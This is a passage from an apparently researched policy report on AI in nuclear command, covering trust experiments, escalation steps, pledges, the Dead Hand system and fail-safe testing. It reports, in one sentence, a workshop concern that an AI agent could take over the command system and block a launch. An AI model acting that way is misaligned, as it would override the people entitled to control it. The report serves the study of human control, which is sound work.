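The worked alarm assumes that the crew will use the extra information well. Experiments give reasons to doubt it.

Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI model assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Some participants saw only the combined verdict, while others saw all three. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed, which meant that agreement was no evidence that it was right.

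| Separate verdicts | Shown to participants? | Followed the AI when it was right | Overruled the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | No | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed | Yes | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | No | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagreed | Yes | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Participants trusted the AI more when they saw that the verdicts agreed, even if the AI was wrong, but those who saw a conflict behaved almost exactly like people who hadn't seen it. Adding written explanations improved accuracy somewhat, mainly because participants followed the AI more often when it was right. The most accurate group, which saw separate verdicts with explanations, was right 66.9 percent of the time, less than the 75 percent they would have scored by always following the AI.

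This result is a reason for caution about the first requirement, showing each channel separately. But it applies more directly to two programs that analyze the same satellite data than to a satellite and a radar, whose agreement is real evidence, unlike the agreement in the experiment. Mishra and colleagues suggest testing a display that shows the separate verdicts only when they conflict. That would suit missile warning poorly, since a commander who requires two kinds of sensor has to see that both detected the missile. Their other suggestions fit better. One is telling users what a conflict implies about reliability, and the other is explaining the conflict itself, whereas each explanation in the experiment supported only its own verdict.

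Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, found that disagreement between advisers changed people's decisions without improving them overall. Participants used advice from an AI to judge whether movie reviews were positive or negative. Some also saw a second opinion, supposedly from another person or another AI. When the second opinion contradicted the AI, participants accepted fewer of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its correct answers, and in the first experiment their accuracy did not change significantly. They also took longer when the two advisers often disagreed. It made little difference whether the second opinion was attributed to a person or an AI.

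The median participant in that first experiment finished in 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds for each review of almost 300 words. Most participants can't have read the reviews carefully. The results may therefore apply better to a leader who has only other people's assessments than to a crew that can examine the sensor data.

In a third experiment, Lu and colleagues let participants choose whether to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once accepted fewer of the AI's errors without rejecting more of its correct answers, but only when the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. This approach is promising for routine events, but in nuclear warning the officer who most needs a second opinion may be too confident to ask for one.

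Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested panels of one, three or five AIs on 348 people. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone wanted a second date. They answered first, saw the AIs' advice and then answered again. Each AI was right 70 percent of the time. With three AIs, a single dissenter made a big difference:

| Task | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous / one dissenter | Switched to a right majority: unanimous / one dissenter |
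|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% / 60% | 90% / 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% / 75% | 54% / 31% |
| Dating | 32% / 65% | 59% / 37% |

The dissenter made people less likely to follow bad advice, but also less willing to accept good advice. Panels of three still led to more accurate answers than a single AI on two of the three tasks, while panels of five did not do significantly better than a single AI. When a panel of five split three to two, seeing its advice did not significantly improve participants' accuracy.

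Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, but a close split also provides less information. If five advisers are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a three-to-two majority is right no more often than a single adviser, because two votes on each side cancel out. A four-to-one majority is right about 93 percent of the time. A display that reports "three of five programs agree" could make the evidence sound stronger than it is, especially if the programs share training data.

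People also use one adviser's support as an excuse to ignore another. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AIs. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5 percent of the time. The researchers could measure this effect, which resembles the selective trust that participants described in the simulated nuclear crisis.

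Showing an AI's own alternatives has limits too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose when the model's first answer was right, but not meaningfully when that answer was wrong. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. A warning display could similarly ask an officer whether the radar has a track in a certain area before showing the overall assessment.

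An organization can also assign a person or an AI to disagree. Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026) proposes an AI "Chief Skeptic" that would make leaders compare competing hypotheses and state numerical probabilities. The article argues that such an AI would have dismantled the case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but it offers no test of the idea, which is easy to believe in hindsight. An AI that objects to every assessment objects to right and wrong ones alike, so its objection is not evidence that an assessment is wrong. It could still be useful if it pointed to evidence that someone could check.

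In these experiments, showing agreement or disagreement mostly changed how much people trusted the advice, with little sign that it helped them tell good advice from bad. None of the participants was watching for missiles, and few had a test that could settle the disagreement. The most valuable part of a display that shows disagreement is therefore probably the evidence that would resolve it. A notice that says only that two programs disagree might have no effect, or might make a crew doubt a correct warning.

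### Would a crew have time to use it?

Seven kinds of information could overwhelm people who have only minutes to read them. One solution is to display a disagreement prominently only when it could change a decision. If a commander would act at a 90 percent probability of attack, a disagreement between 95 and 99 percent doesn't matter, but one between 60 and 95 percent does. Other decisions have lower thresholds, so a disagreement between 10 and 50 percent might not affect a launch but could determine whether bomber crews go to their aircraft.

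The display could let users open the remaining detail when they want it. Naval officers who tried early versions of an experimental decision aid in the 1990s asked for this kind of access to raw data. But the dissent should stay on the main screen, because the test of labels and dots suggests that people can miss information they have to open.

Visible disagreement could also paralyze a leader, and if the attack is real, silo-based missiles might be destroyed before they can be launched. ICD 203 partly addresses this problem by requiring reports to begin with a clear main message, even when they include contrary information. A display can do the same. Leaders can also decide before a crisis what to do if the evidence still conflicts. For a country with submarines that would survive an attack, the sensible default is not to launch. That default is harder to accept for a country that expects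 to lose most of its weapons. The default may also tempt an attacker to create conflicting evidence by disabling a radar, which is another reason to show when and why a sensor went out of service.

### Would anyone dissent, and would leaders listen?

Required dissent can become a formality. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion article, warns that the analytic standards could become performative. If a display always has a box for objections, someone will fill it with a standard caveat, and crews will learn to skip it. It would be better to leave the box empty when nobody disagrees and to record how often each person or program objects. Exercises could then show which objections tend to be right.

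Disagreement that people hide out of fear is harder to display. According to The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’*, two former officials and a current one said some American analysts avoid writing assessments that conflict with the White House's views because they fear retaliation. The article also says the CIA has stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of different agencies. A CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully" in the process. If the officials are right, a display would show agreement because people had kept quiet. Sensor disagreements are less vulnerable to this because software can display them without anyone having to object. Participants in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop thought hierarchical cultures could silence dissent, so a crew could record its judgments before senior officers give theirs.

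A leader who sees two assessments can also choose the more convenient one. Officials had the dissents in the Iraq estimate and went to war anyway. Removing the dissent would not solve the problem, since a leader can also reject a consensus or ask for a new one. Naming the deciding evidence before it arrives might help. If the display shows at minute 5 that the analyst expects no radar track by minute 11, everyone on the conference call knows the test before the result. The president can still ignore that result, but the officers on the call will have seen it too.

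## Which steps should machines be forbidden to take?

A display of conflicting evidence helps only if people read it before the warning leads to action. If software has already sent bombers into the air or passed launch authority to a lower command, an analyst's objection comes too late. A ban on automated escalation would reserve such steps for people. But escalation can mean anything from a change in alert level to a missile launch, so a rule that only forbids machines to launch nuclear weapons would still let them take most escalatory steps.

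### Seven steps from a warning to a launch

Governments that promise human control rarely specify which steps it covers. The division below is an inference from past false alarms and from how the American warning system works.

| Step | What software could do alone | What a person would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an alert | Pass sensor reports to command centers, marked as unconfirmed | Whether the country is under attack |
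| Raising readiness | Show which units could be ready, and how soon | Whether to order crews to their aircraft |
| Dispersing forces | Plan routes and check fuel | Whether trucks, submarines or bombers should leave their bases |
| Delegating authority | Report that it has lost contact with the leader | Whether the leader is dead or cut off, and who may now give orders |
| Choosing a strike option | Estimate the effects of each option | Which option to choose, if any |
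| Transmitting an order | Encrypt, route and repeat it | Whether to issue, change or cancel it |
| Launching | Check the missile, then guide it in flight | Whether the order is genuine, and the final act of launching |

Sending an alert is the only step that software should be allowed to take alone. People can correct a false alert before anything changes outside the command centers, and delaying a true one uses up time that leaders need. In November 1979, NORAD's system automatically sent a false warning to other centers, but officers at those centers had direct sensor data showing that it was false. If the system had also ordered bombers into the air, the officers would have had to recall planes that the Soviet Union might already have seen.

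An automatic alert becomes an automatic action if people have orders to obey it. Before the false alarm of June 1980, SAC's duty officer was supposed to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. A faulty circuit in practice determined the order for crews to start their engines, but a person gave it, so a simple ban on autonomous action would not have prevented it. A useful ban would also cover standing orders that require people to escalate because of an automated alert. The Air Force adopted something close to this after the false alarm, when it told the duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data before alerting the force.

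Raising readiness and dispersing forces are dangerous mainly because an opponent can see them. Crews can shut down bomber engines within minutes, but the other side may have reacted by then. Dispersal is the harder case because mobile launchers parked at a base are easy to destroy, and a state whose missiles will survive has less reason to launch early. A government could therefore reasonably want software to order the launchers out as soon as satellites detect a launch. But the opponent can't tell whether they are leaving to hide or to fire, and if both states automated this step, each dispersal could set off the other. A ban on automating these steps could exempt protective measures that outsiders can't see and that bring no weapon closer to use, such as switching to a backup communications line.

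A machine that delegates launch authority determines who can use nuclear weapons, even though it doesn't pick targets or fire anything itself. It must first establish that the leader is dead or unreachable, but a broken cable, a cyberattack and a destroyed capital can all look the same from a distant bunker. Leaders can instead delegate authority in advance, as President Eisenhower did in the late 1950s when he authorized some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack had cut them off from him. That had its own risks, but a commander still had to judge whether the conditions applied.

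Requiring a person to choose the strike option means little if software has already narrowed the list and the president has five minutes to read it. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) worries that commanders under pressure will receive algorithm-generated menus that leave out more creative solutions. A rule could require that every list include the option not to strike and that staff be able to explain what the software left out.

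It is also unclear how specific the president's approval must be. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi describes how a president might approve one broad option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region would hit their targets without separate approval. No American nuclear weapon works this way now, but Vaddi thinks people may see benefits in it in 30 years. Chris McGuire, another former official in the same conversation, would probably rule out fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, because their military advantage might be small.

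Software has to transmit orders, but a ban at this step would stop it from sending any order without proof that an authorized person issued it. Kimball suggests that nuclear states discuss automated "firebreaks", which would disallow AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. The simplest firebreak would reject any command without that proof.

A ban on automated escalation does not settle whether machines may stop people from escalating. A more ambitious firebreak might stop a launch that software classified as mistaken, but that would conflict with the requirement that a president's order always get through, and an adversary could try to trigger the firebreak. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a workshop where participants raised a similar possibility, that an AI agent could take over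 the system and prevent a launch.

### What governments have promised

The Biden administration made the American promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, pledging to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Vaddi calls this a first among the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). McGuire, who had suggested a pledge while working at the White House in 2021, recalls that defense officials found the idea weird. He thinks it slipped into the review almost because they had bigger problems.

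The United States, Britain and France made a joint version of the promise that year in a UN working paper. They promised to keep people in control of, and involved in, every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. That may be an advantage, because the promise then applies to any kind of software and governments can't avoid it by arguing over what counts as AI.

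"Informing" is the most important word in both promises because it extends them to the warnings and options behind a decision. Read broadly, it covers software that filters satellite detections before a crew sees them. But neither text defines "critical", so a government could decide that filtering doesn't qualify. Keeping a person in the loop also doesn't guarantee human control. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), Paul Scharre argued that the Patriot crews of 2003 were nominally in control of their batteries but didn't understand the automation well enough to control it in practice.

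The broad wording has not spread far. Shanahan notes that the State Department included almost the same sentence in its draft of a political declaration on military AI, as a best practice for all governments that joined. The published declaration contains no reference to nuclear weapons.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers choosing a strike option, and probably delegating that choice, but not the warnings that precede it. Vaddi considers the statement a diplomatic success but wouldn't call it an agreement. The two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting.

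President Trump and Xi went further in one respect when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, because what they reportedly agreed extends beyond nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement to CNBC the next day. He said humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Depending on what counts as major, this could include dispersing missiles or raising readiness.

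Bessent's word for the human role, "involved", is weaker than "control", because a person who approves a recommendation without reading it is involved but not in control. In the same interview, Bessent also described the understanding more narrowly, as a rule that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Trump and Xi had agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News). That channel would be an obvious place to define the terms.

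### American law and military policy

In its defense authorization act for 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The safeguards it listed include the validation of messages from command authorities and the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. The provision addresses transmission and launch more directly than the international promises do. But it is a statement of policy with no penalty, and it does not cover the warnings and advice a president receives before deciding.

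The Biden administration came closer to a ban in October 2024, when it prohibited national security agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. A later president can change this executive policy without Congress's approval.

Legislators have proposed stricter laws. A 2023 bill would have barred federal spending on the launch of a nuclear weapon by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but that Congress did not pass it. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability, judgment and skills as the military adopts AI. Frudd reports that neither had passed by late November.

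The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, allows them, though it is sometimes mistaken for a ban. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For a conventional weapon, that can mean a person activates it and the weapon then selects its own targets. The directive governs weapons, so a program that classifies missile plumes or ranks strike options falls outside its main rule. McGuire explains that the United States has opposed bans on fully autonomous weapons because it expects to need them. In September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

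### The United Nations and Russia

The broadest rule comes from countries without nuclear weapons. In the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted on December 1, 2025, member states demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI. This rule covers all seven steps, because alerts, movements and orders all pass through those systems.

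The Assembly also urged nuclear states to publish policies explaining how they would put this into practice and affirming that AI systems will "not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". That affirmation is narrower than the demand for control over the whole system, because a state could honor it while letting software raise readiness automatically.

The General Assembly resolution is not legally binding, and no nuclear state voted for it. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

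Britain, France and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. The objection has some basis, since the benefits the Assembly mentioned concern disarmament, such as better verification. Switzerland raised the same point but voted in favor. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate also said that the text did not account for the specifics of ensuring human control over nuclear weapons. Egypt complained that the sponsors had given up much of the original ambition and that the nuclear states had refused to support the text anyway. Mexico, which wrote the draft, had assured delegations that the text would create no new mechanism or process, as recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

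The American vote was part of a wider change. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported a more general resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed its successor in 2025. The U.S. delegation said the text could lead to a global regime with centralized control over a critical technology. A government can believe in human control and still vote against such a text, but its vote makes it harder to turn separate national promises into a common rule.

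Of the five recognized nuclear powers, Russia has promised the least about human control over nuclear decisions. The Federation of American Scientists reported in June 2025 that four of the five had made political statements on the subject, and the known pledges include none from Russia. RSIS reports that Russian diplomats called it premature for the General Assembly to discuss AI in nuclear command before the nuclear states had done so themselves. In 2024, Russia and North Korea cast the only committee votes against the first resolution on military AI, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

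Russia wants the United Nations to discuss AI, but not its military use. In November 2026, a committee voted 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, to adopt a Russian resolution on governing AI. The drafters left out military applications, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*. None of this proves that Russia lets machines make nuclear decisions, since a state can keep people in control without promising to.

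Trump, Xi and Putin could have filled the gap when they met in Shenzhen, but their joint declaration did not mention AI or human control. The full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Putin said afterward that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

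The Non-Proliferation Treaty might also have provided a common rule, because all five recognized nuclear powers belong to it. But its May 2026 review conference ended without consensus, as UA.News' *UN Committee Supports Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* reports, so it produced no agreed commitment on AI.

### The steps that existing rules leave open

As of December 2026, no treaty specifically forbids a state to automate any of the seven steps.

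| Rule | Standing | Steps it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French promise, 2022 | Political promise | Choosing, transmitting and launching; also alerts, if they are "critical" | Readiness and dispersal |
| U.S.-China statement, 2024 | Political promise | Choosing a strike option; probably delegation | Alerts, readiness and dispersal |
| U.S. defense authorization act for 2025 | Law that states a policy | Transmitting and launching | Most earlier steps |
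| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Internal policy | A weapon's use of force | Software that warns or advises |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Not legally binding | All seven | What "control and oversight" requires |
| Trump-Xi understanding, 2026 | Described by officials, no text published | "Major military actions" | What counts as major or as involvement |

Most of these rules protect the decision to use nuclear weapons better than they protect the information behind it. They do least to limit automated steps that raise readiness or disperse forces. Sending bomber crews to their aircraft, for example, neither informs nor carries out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, so even the broad promise of 2022 may not apply. Yet these are the steps an opponent is most likely to see and respond to.

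Extending a complete ban to warnings would go too far. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong because he expects AI to be very useful for detection and early warning. In the CSIS debate, Sarah Mineiro, a space and defense specialist, argued that AI is suitable for almost the entire system except the automated release of nuclear weapons, and pointed out that it already helps process missile-warning data. Scharre replied that AI might seem reliable in peacetime and then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data. Both opposed automated release but disagreed about the earlier steps.

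Conditions would suit those steps better than a ban. Shanahan thinks leaders should require staff to disclose any use of generative AI (software that produces text or images) in assessments that support nuclear options. The workshop participants worried less about AI output that people could check without time pressure than about output meant for a rapid decision. A rule for alerts and options based on both ideas could let software contribute if the recipient knows that it did and has the time and evidence to reject its answer. A stricter rule for readiness and dispersal could require an order from a named commander who has seen the underlying sensor reports.

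A treaty could make such conditions common to all nuclear states. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports that an assembly of laureates and experts in Rome called in July for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. The treaty would need to define "reckless", because no government will admit that its own use of AI is reckless. A list of forbidden steps would be easier to negotiate, though verifying compliance would be a separate problem.

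### The Soviet system for retaliation after a decapitation strike

The best-known example of partly automated retaliation is the Soviet system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand. What the public knows about it comes largely from Bruce Blair, who described it in 1993, and Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who worked on it. The journalist David Hoffman drew on Yarynich's account and on documents for his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*. In outline, the system was supposed to work like this:

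1. In a crisis, Soviet leaders would activate it or give preliminary permission.
2. Sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as shocks in the ground, flashes and radiation.
3. If there had been explosions and the links to the military leadership were dead, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
4. The officers could then launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

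The Soviet military tested Perimeter in November 1984, when a command rocket's signal launched a missile from another site, and put the system into service in 1985. According to Hoffman, the Soviets had considered a fully automatic version but rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Its present design is secret, and accounts differ on how much of the checking was automatic.

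On this evidence, Perimeter could not start a nuclear war by itself. The step it came closest to automating was the delegation of authority. People in the bunker still had to act, but they would have been cut off from their commanders, with little evidence except what the system gave them. That is a much weaker human check than a conference call among several command centers.

A system with command rockets is not necessarily automatic. From the 1960s until 1991, the United States also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but people had to issue the order and launch the rockets.

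Perimeter also had a defensible purpose. A leader who expects to die in the first minutes of an attack has a strong reason to launch on a doubtful warning. If retaliation will follow even after the leader's death, the leader can wait to see whether the warning is real. An automated system could therefore make an accidental war less likely.

### The proposal for an American version

In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed something similar in the War on the Rocks article *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. They concluded that the United States might need an AI system with predetermined responses that "detects, decides, and directs" its strategic forces.

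Their case is stronger than the nickname suggests because the responses would be "predetermined". A president could choose them in peacetime, after weeks of advice, instead of in a few minutes while frightened and half informed. In that sense a person would still decide. An enemy would also gain less by killing the president. As Schwartz and Horowitz argue about automated nuclear threats in general, a threat may be more effective if nobody can lose their nerve at the last moment.

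By this reasoning, the U.S.-China statement has a loophole, because a government could claim that it had kept human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons if its president had made that decision in advance. The American promise of 2022 is harder to evade because it also requires a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the decision, which surely include recognizing an attack.

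This is also the proposal's weakest point, because a president can choose a response in advance but can't know in advance whether an attack is happening. A system that retaliated in response to NORAD's false display in November 1979 would have started a war. A system that waited for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did, would have avoided that mistake, but it would also have much less need for speed, which was Lowther and McGiffin's main reason for automation.

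A rough calculation shows how reliable such a system would have to be. If a mistaken retaliation is as bad as a real attack, the system reduces the danger only when

f < a × r + w

where f is the yearly chance that it retaliates by mistake, a is the yearly chance of a deliberate attack without it, r is the share of those attacks that it deters, and w is the reduction in the yearly chance that leaders launch on a false alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 1 in 1,000, r is one half and w is also 1 in 1,000. The system must then make a mistake less than once in about 670 years. Engineers who saw no mistakes would need about 2,000 years of realistic operation to be 95 percent confident of that. Simulations could supply those years quickly, but only for situations that somebody had thought to include.

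Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and strongly supported military AI, rejected the idea soon after the article appeared. He said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. Scharre's objection about training data is especially strong here, because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack and no officer would be there to notice that something didn't make sense.

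The threat would also deter only opponents who knew about it, but the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Publicizing the system would solve that problem, but a third party that wanted to provoke a war would then know what to imitate.

The United States has less need for such a system than the Soviet Union had, because its submarines could retaliate later. Retaliation would still require a living person with the authority to order it and a working link to the submarines. More successors in separate places and sturdier communications would address both needs without relying on a machine to recognize an attack. ChinaTalk's introduction to the interview with Vaddi and McGuire includes the claim that the United States doesn't need an automated nuclear chain of command but Russia does. The case for automation is stronger for a state that relies more on land-based missiles and fears losing its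 whole leadership at once. Even that state could delegate authority to people in advance, as Eisenhower did, and use automation only to carry their messages. Automating the decision itself would add a capability only if everyone with that authority were dead or out of reach.

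## How could anyone check that the safeguards work?

A government can forbid software from raising the readiness of its forces and still not know whether some program in its warning system could do so. In June 1980, NORAD's crew could not see what their own computers were sending to other command centers. Finding such weaknesses before a crisis takes deliberate checking, and the United States could build on its existing practice of fail-safe reviews.

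### Fail-safe reviews

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it ends up in a harmless state when part of it breaks. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) traces one of the first nuclear uses of the term to a 1958 Air Force memo. Bombers could take off on a warning but would not continue to their targets without a specific order, so a bomber with a broken radio would not attack. The term now covers any safeguard against unauthorized, accidental or mistaken use, such as coded locks on weapons.

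A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent examination of those safeguards. The United States is the only country known to have carried out comprehensive reviews. A commission carried out the first between 1990 and 1992. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) credits it with more than 50 steps to prevent nuclear use by mistake. Few of the results are public, but in the late 1990s the Navy added coded control devices to its Trident missiles. Congress ordered a second review in 2022, and the Pentagon's plan for it covered warning systems as well as weapons. Both times, the reviewers had access to secrets but were not part of the nuclear enterprise.

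The second review ended in 2024, and its findings are secret, so outsiders can't tell what the reviewers tested or whether anyone fixed the problems they found. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* states that Congress received a briefing. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet heard the findings, but the Initiative is more likely to know because it worked with Congress to get the review ordered.

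Isabelle Williams's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) calls for new reviews that take AI into account. Williams argues that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central to decisions, and that engineers can adequately test a technology. If the third fails, any review has a problem, because reviews depend on tests. But even if reviewers can't establish that an AI program is reliable, they can find out where a state uses it and recommend removing it where an error would be too dangerous.

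### Who checks, and against what standard?

*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, from the Federation of American Scientists, has the most concrete testing plan. Five American defense and nuclear agencies would write the framework, and Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would apply it. They would measure how often a model invents information, using data similar to what it would handle in service. They would also watch how operators use the model when tired, distracted or under pressure, and stage attacks on the software and its users.

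This plan gives Strategic Command a conflict of interest that a fail-safe review tries to avoid. The command knows best how crews work, but it also wants to use the AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review for systems close to nuclear operations, along with audit logs and a risk-based approval process.

*Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction* (Bianco and Paul, 2024) presents a framework, developed for the European Leadership Network, that was designed for states to use alone and immediately. The framework covers the combined effects of six technologies, including AI, cyberattacks and deepfakes. For example, a crew that knows deepfakes are common may doubt genuine information after a cyberattack. The framework's guardrails are recommendations on training, good practice, continuing assessment and public pledges. Bianco and Paul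 wanted to discuss these first with the United States, Britain and France. The framework also includes a checklist of open-ended questions for states that don't want to adopt the guardrails but might audit themselves.

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) is a technical primer written for the Institute for Security and Technology, not a testing scheme. Its most useful distinction for testers is between deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, and software that doesn't. Planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred programs whose logic they could predict and verify.

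| Proposal | Who checks | What they examine | What would stop a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026 | Independent reviewers in each nuclear state | Where AI is in use and what weaknesses it creates | A government's decision to act on the findings |
| Federation of American Scientists, risk framework | Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office | False output, operators' reliance on AI, resistance to attack | No stated threshold |
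| Mishra and Reiner, 2025 | Nobody assigned | Types of AI and how predictable they are | No stated threshold |
| Bianco and Paul, 2024 | Each state, auditing itself | Combined effects of six technologies | The state's own judgment; open-ended questions have no pass mark |

All four are weakest in the last column. A secretive state can easily accept a self-audit, but without a pass mark it can also conclude that everything is fine. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI in defense systems should have to meet established risk thresholds like any other safety-critical technology, and warns of a race to the bottom otherwise.

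War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes such a threshold, a numerical ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch, modeled on the rules for civilian nuclear plants. Proving that a system stays below the ceiling is difficult. If it were one in a million per year (an invented figure), engineers who only waited for accidental launches would need about three million years without one to be 95 percent confident that the system met it.

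They would have to test each barrier separately and multiply the results. If a serious false alarm occurs once a year and must get past three independent barriers, each of which fails one time in 100, the yearly risk is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in a million

About 300 trials of each barrier without a failure would support that estimate. But if 1 percent of the first barrier's failures also defeat the other two, the risk is at least 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the ceiling. So a numerical limit is useful only if testers also look for failures the barriers share.

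### Tests for the three safeguards

The tests below are inferred from how each safeguard is supposed to work, not taken from published procedures. They should all be run on a separate copy of the warning system, because the false alarm of November 1979 began during a software test on computers that were connected to live screens.

To test dual-channel sensing, engineers would run the same recorded data through the copy twice, the second time with a fault inserted into only one channel, such as a false missile plume in the satellite data. The radar reports from both runs should be identical. If they differ, the fault has affected the radar channel. This comparison is exact for deterministic software, but software whose output varies needs many runs before testers can tell the fault's effect from ordinary variation.

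The number of tests matters because even a little leakage between channels makes a double alarm much less reliable. If 300 inserted faults all stay in their own channel, the true share that would cross could still be as high as 1 percent. In the earlier worked example, a 1 percent share cut the chance that a double alarm was real from 90 to 45 percent. About 3,000 clean tests would lower the upper limit to 0.1 percent, which would put that chance at 82 percent. These limits apply only to faults like those the engineers thought to insert.

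Testing with a fault in only one channel also can't reveal a blind spot that both share. To look for one, testers could show both channels the same unusual but harmless event, such as the launch of a rare type of research rocket, and check whether both programs misjudge it. They could also disconnect a radar and check that the display reports it as out of service rather than showing that it detected no threat.

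A display that shows disagreement needs drills with real crews. In some drills the dissenting analyst would be right, and in others wrong, without the crew knowing which. Sometimes the analyst should doubt a false alarm, and sometimes warn of an attack that the software has dismissed. A simple score is

benefit = share of right dissents the crew accepts − share of wrong dissents the crew accepts

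A crew's score in drills is the percentage of correct dissents it accepts minus the percentage of mistaken ones. A crew that accepts 60 percent of each scores zero, because the display has made it more doubtful but no better at judging. The drills should include mistaken dissents, or a crew could do well by always agreeing with the dissenter and would learn a bad habit. Some crews should also run the same drills without seeing the dissent, because otherwise no one can tell whether the display made a difference.

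Suppose crews in these drills accept 70 percent of right dissents and 50 percent of wrong ones. Researchers would need about 93 drills of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At one drill a week, that would take more than three and a half years, so they would have to pool results from many crews.

Checking the ban on automated escalation is mostly a matter of tracing connections:

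1. List every program, message, standing order and person that can affect the readiness of nuclear forces.
2. Draw an arrow wherever one of them can trigger another.
3. Remove every person who has the time, evidence and authority to refuse.
4. Look for any remaining route from a sensor or computer to a change in readiness.

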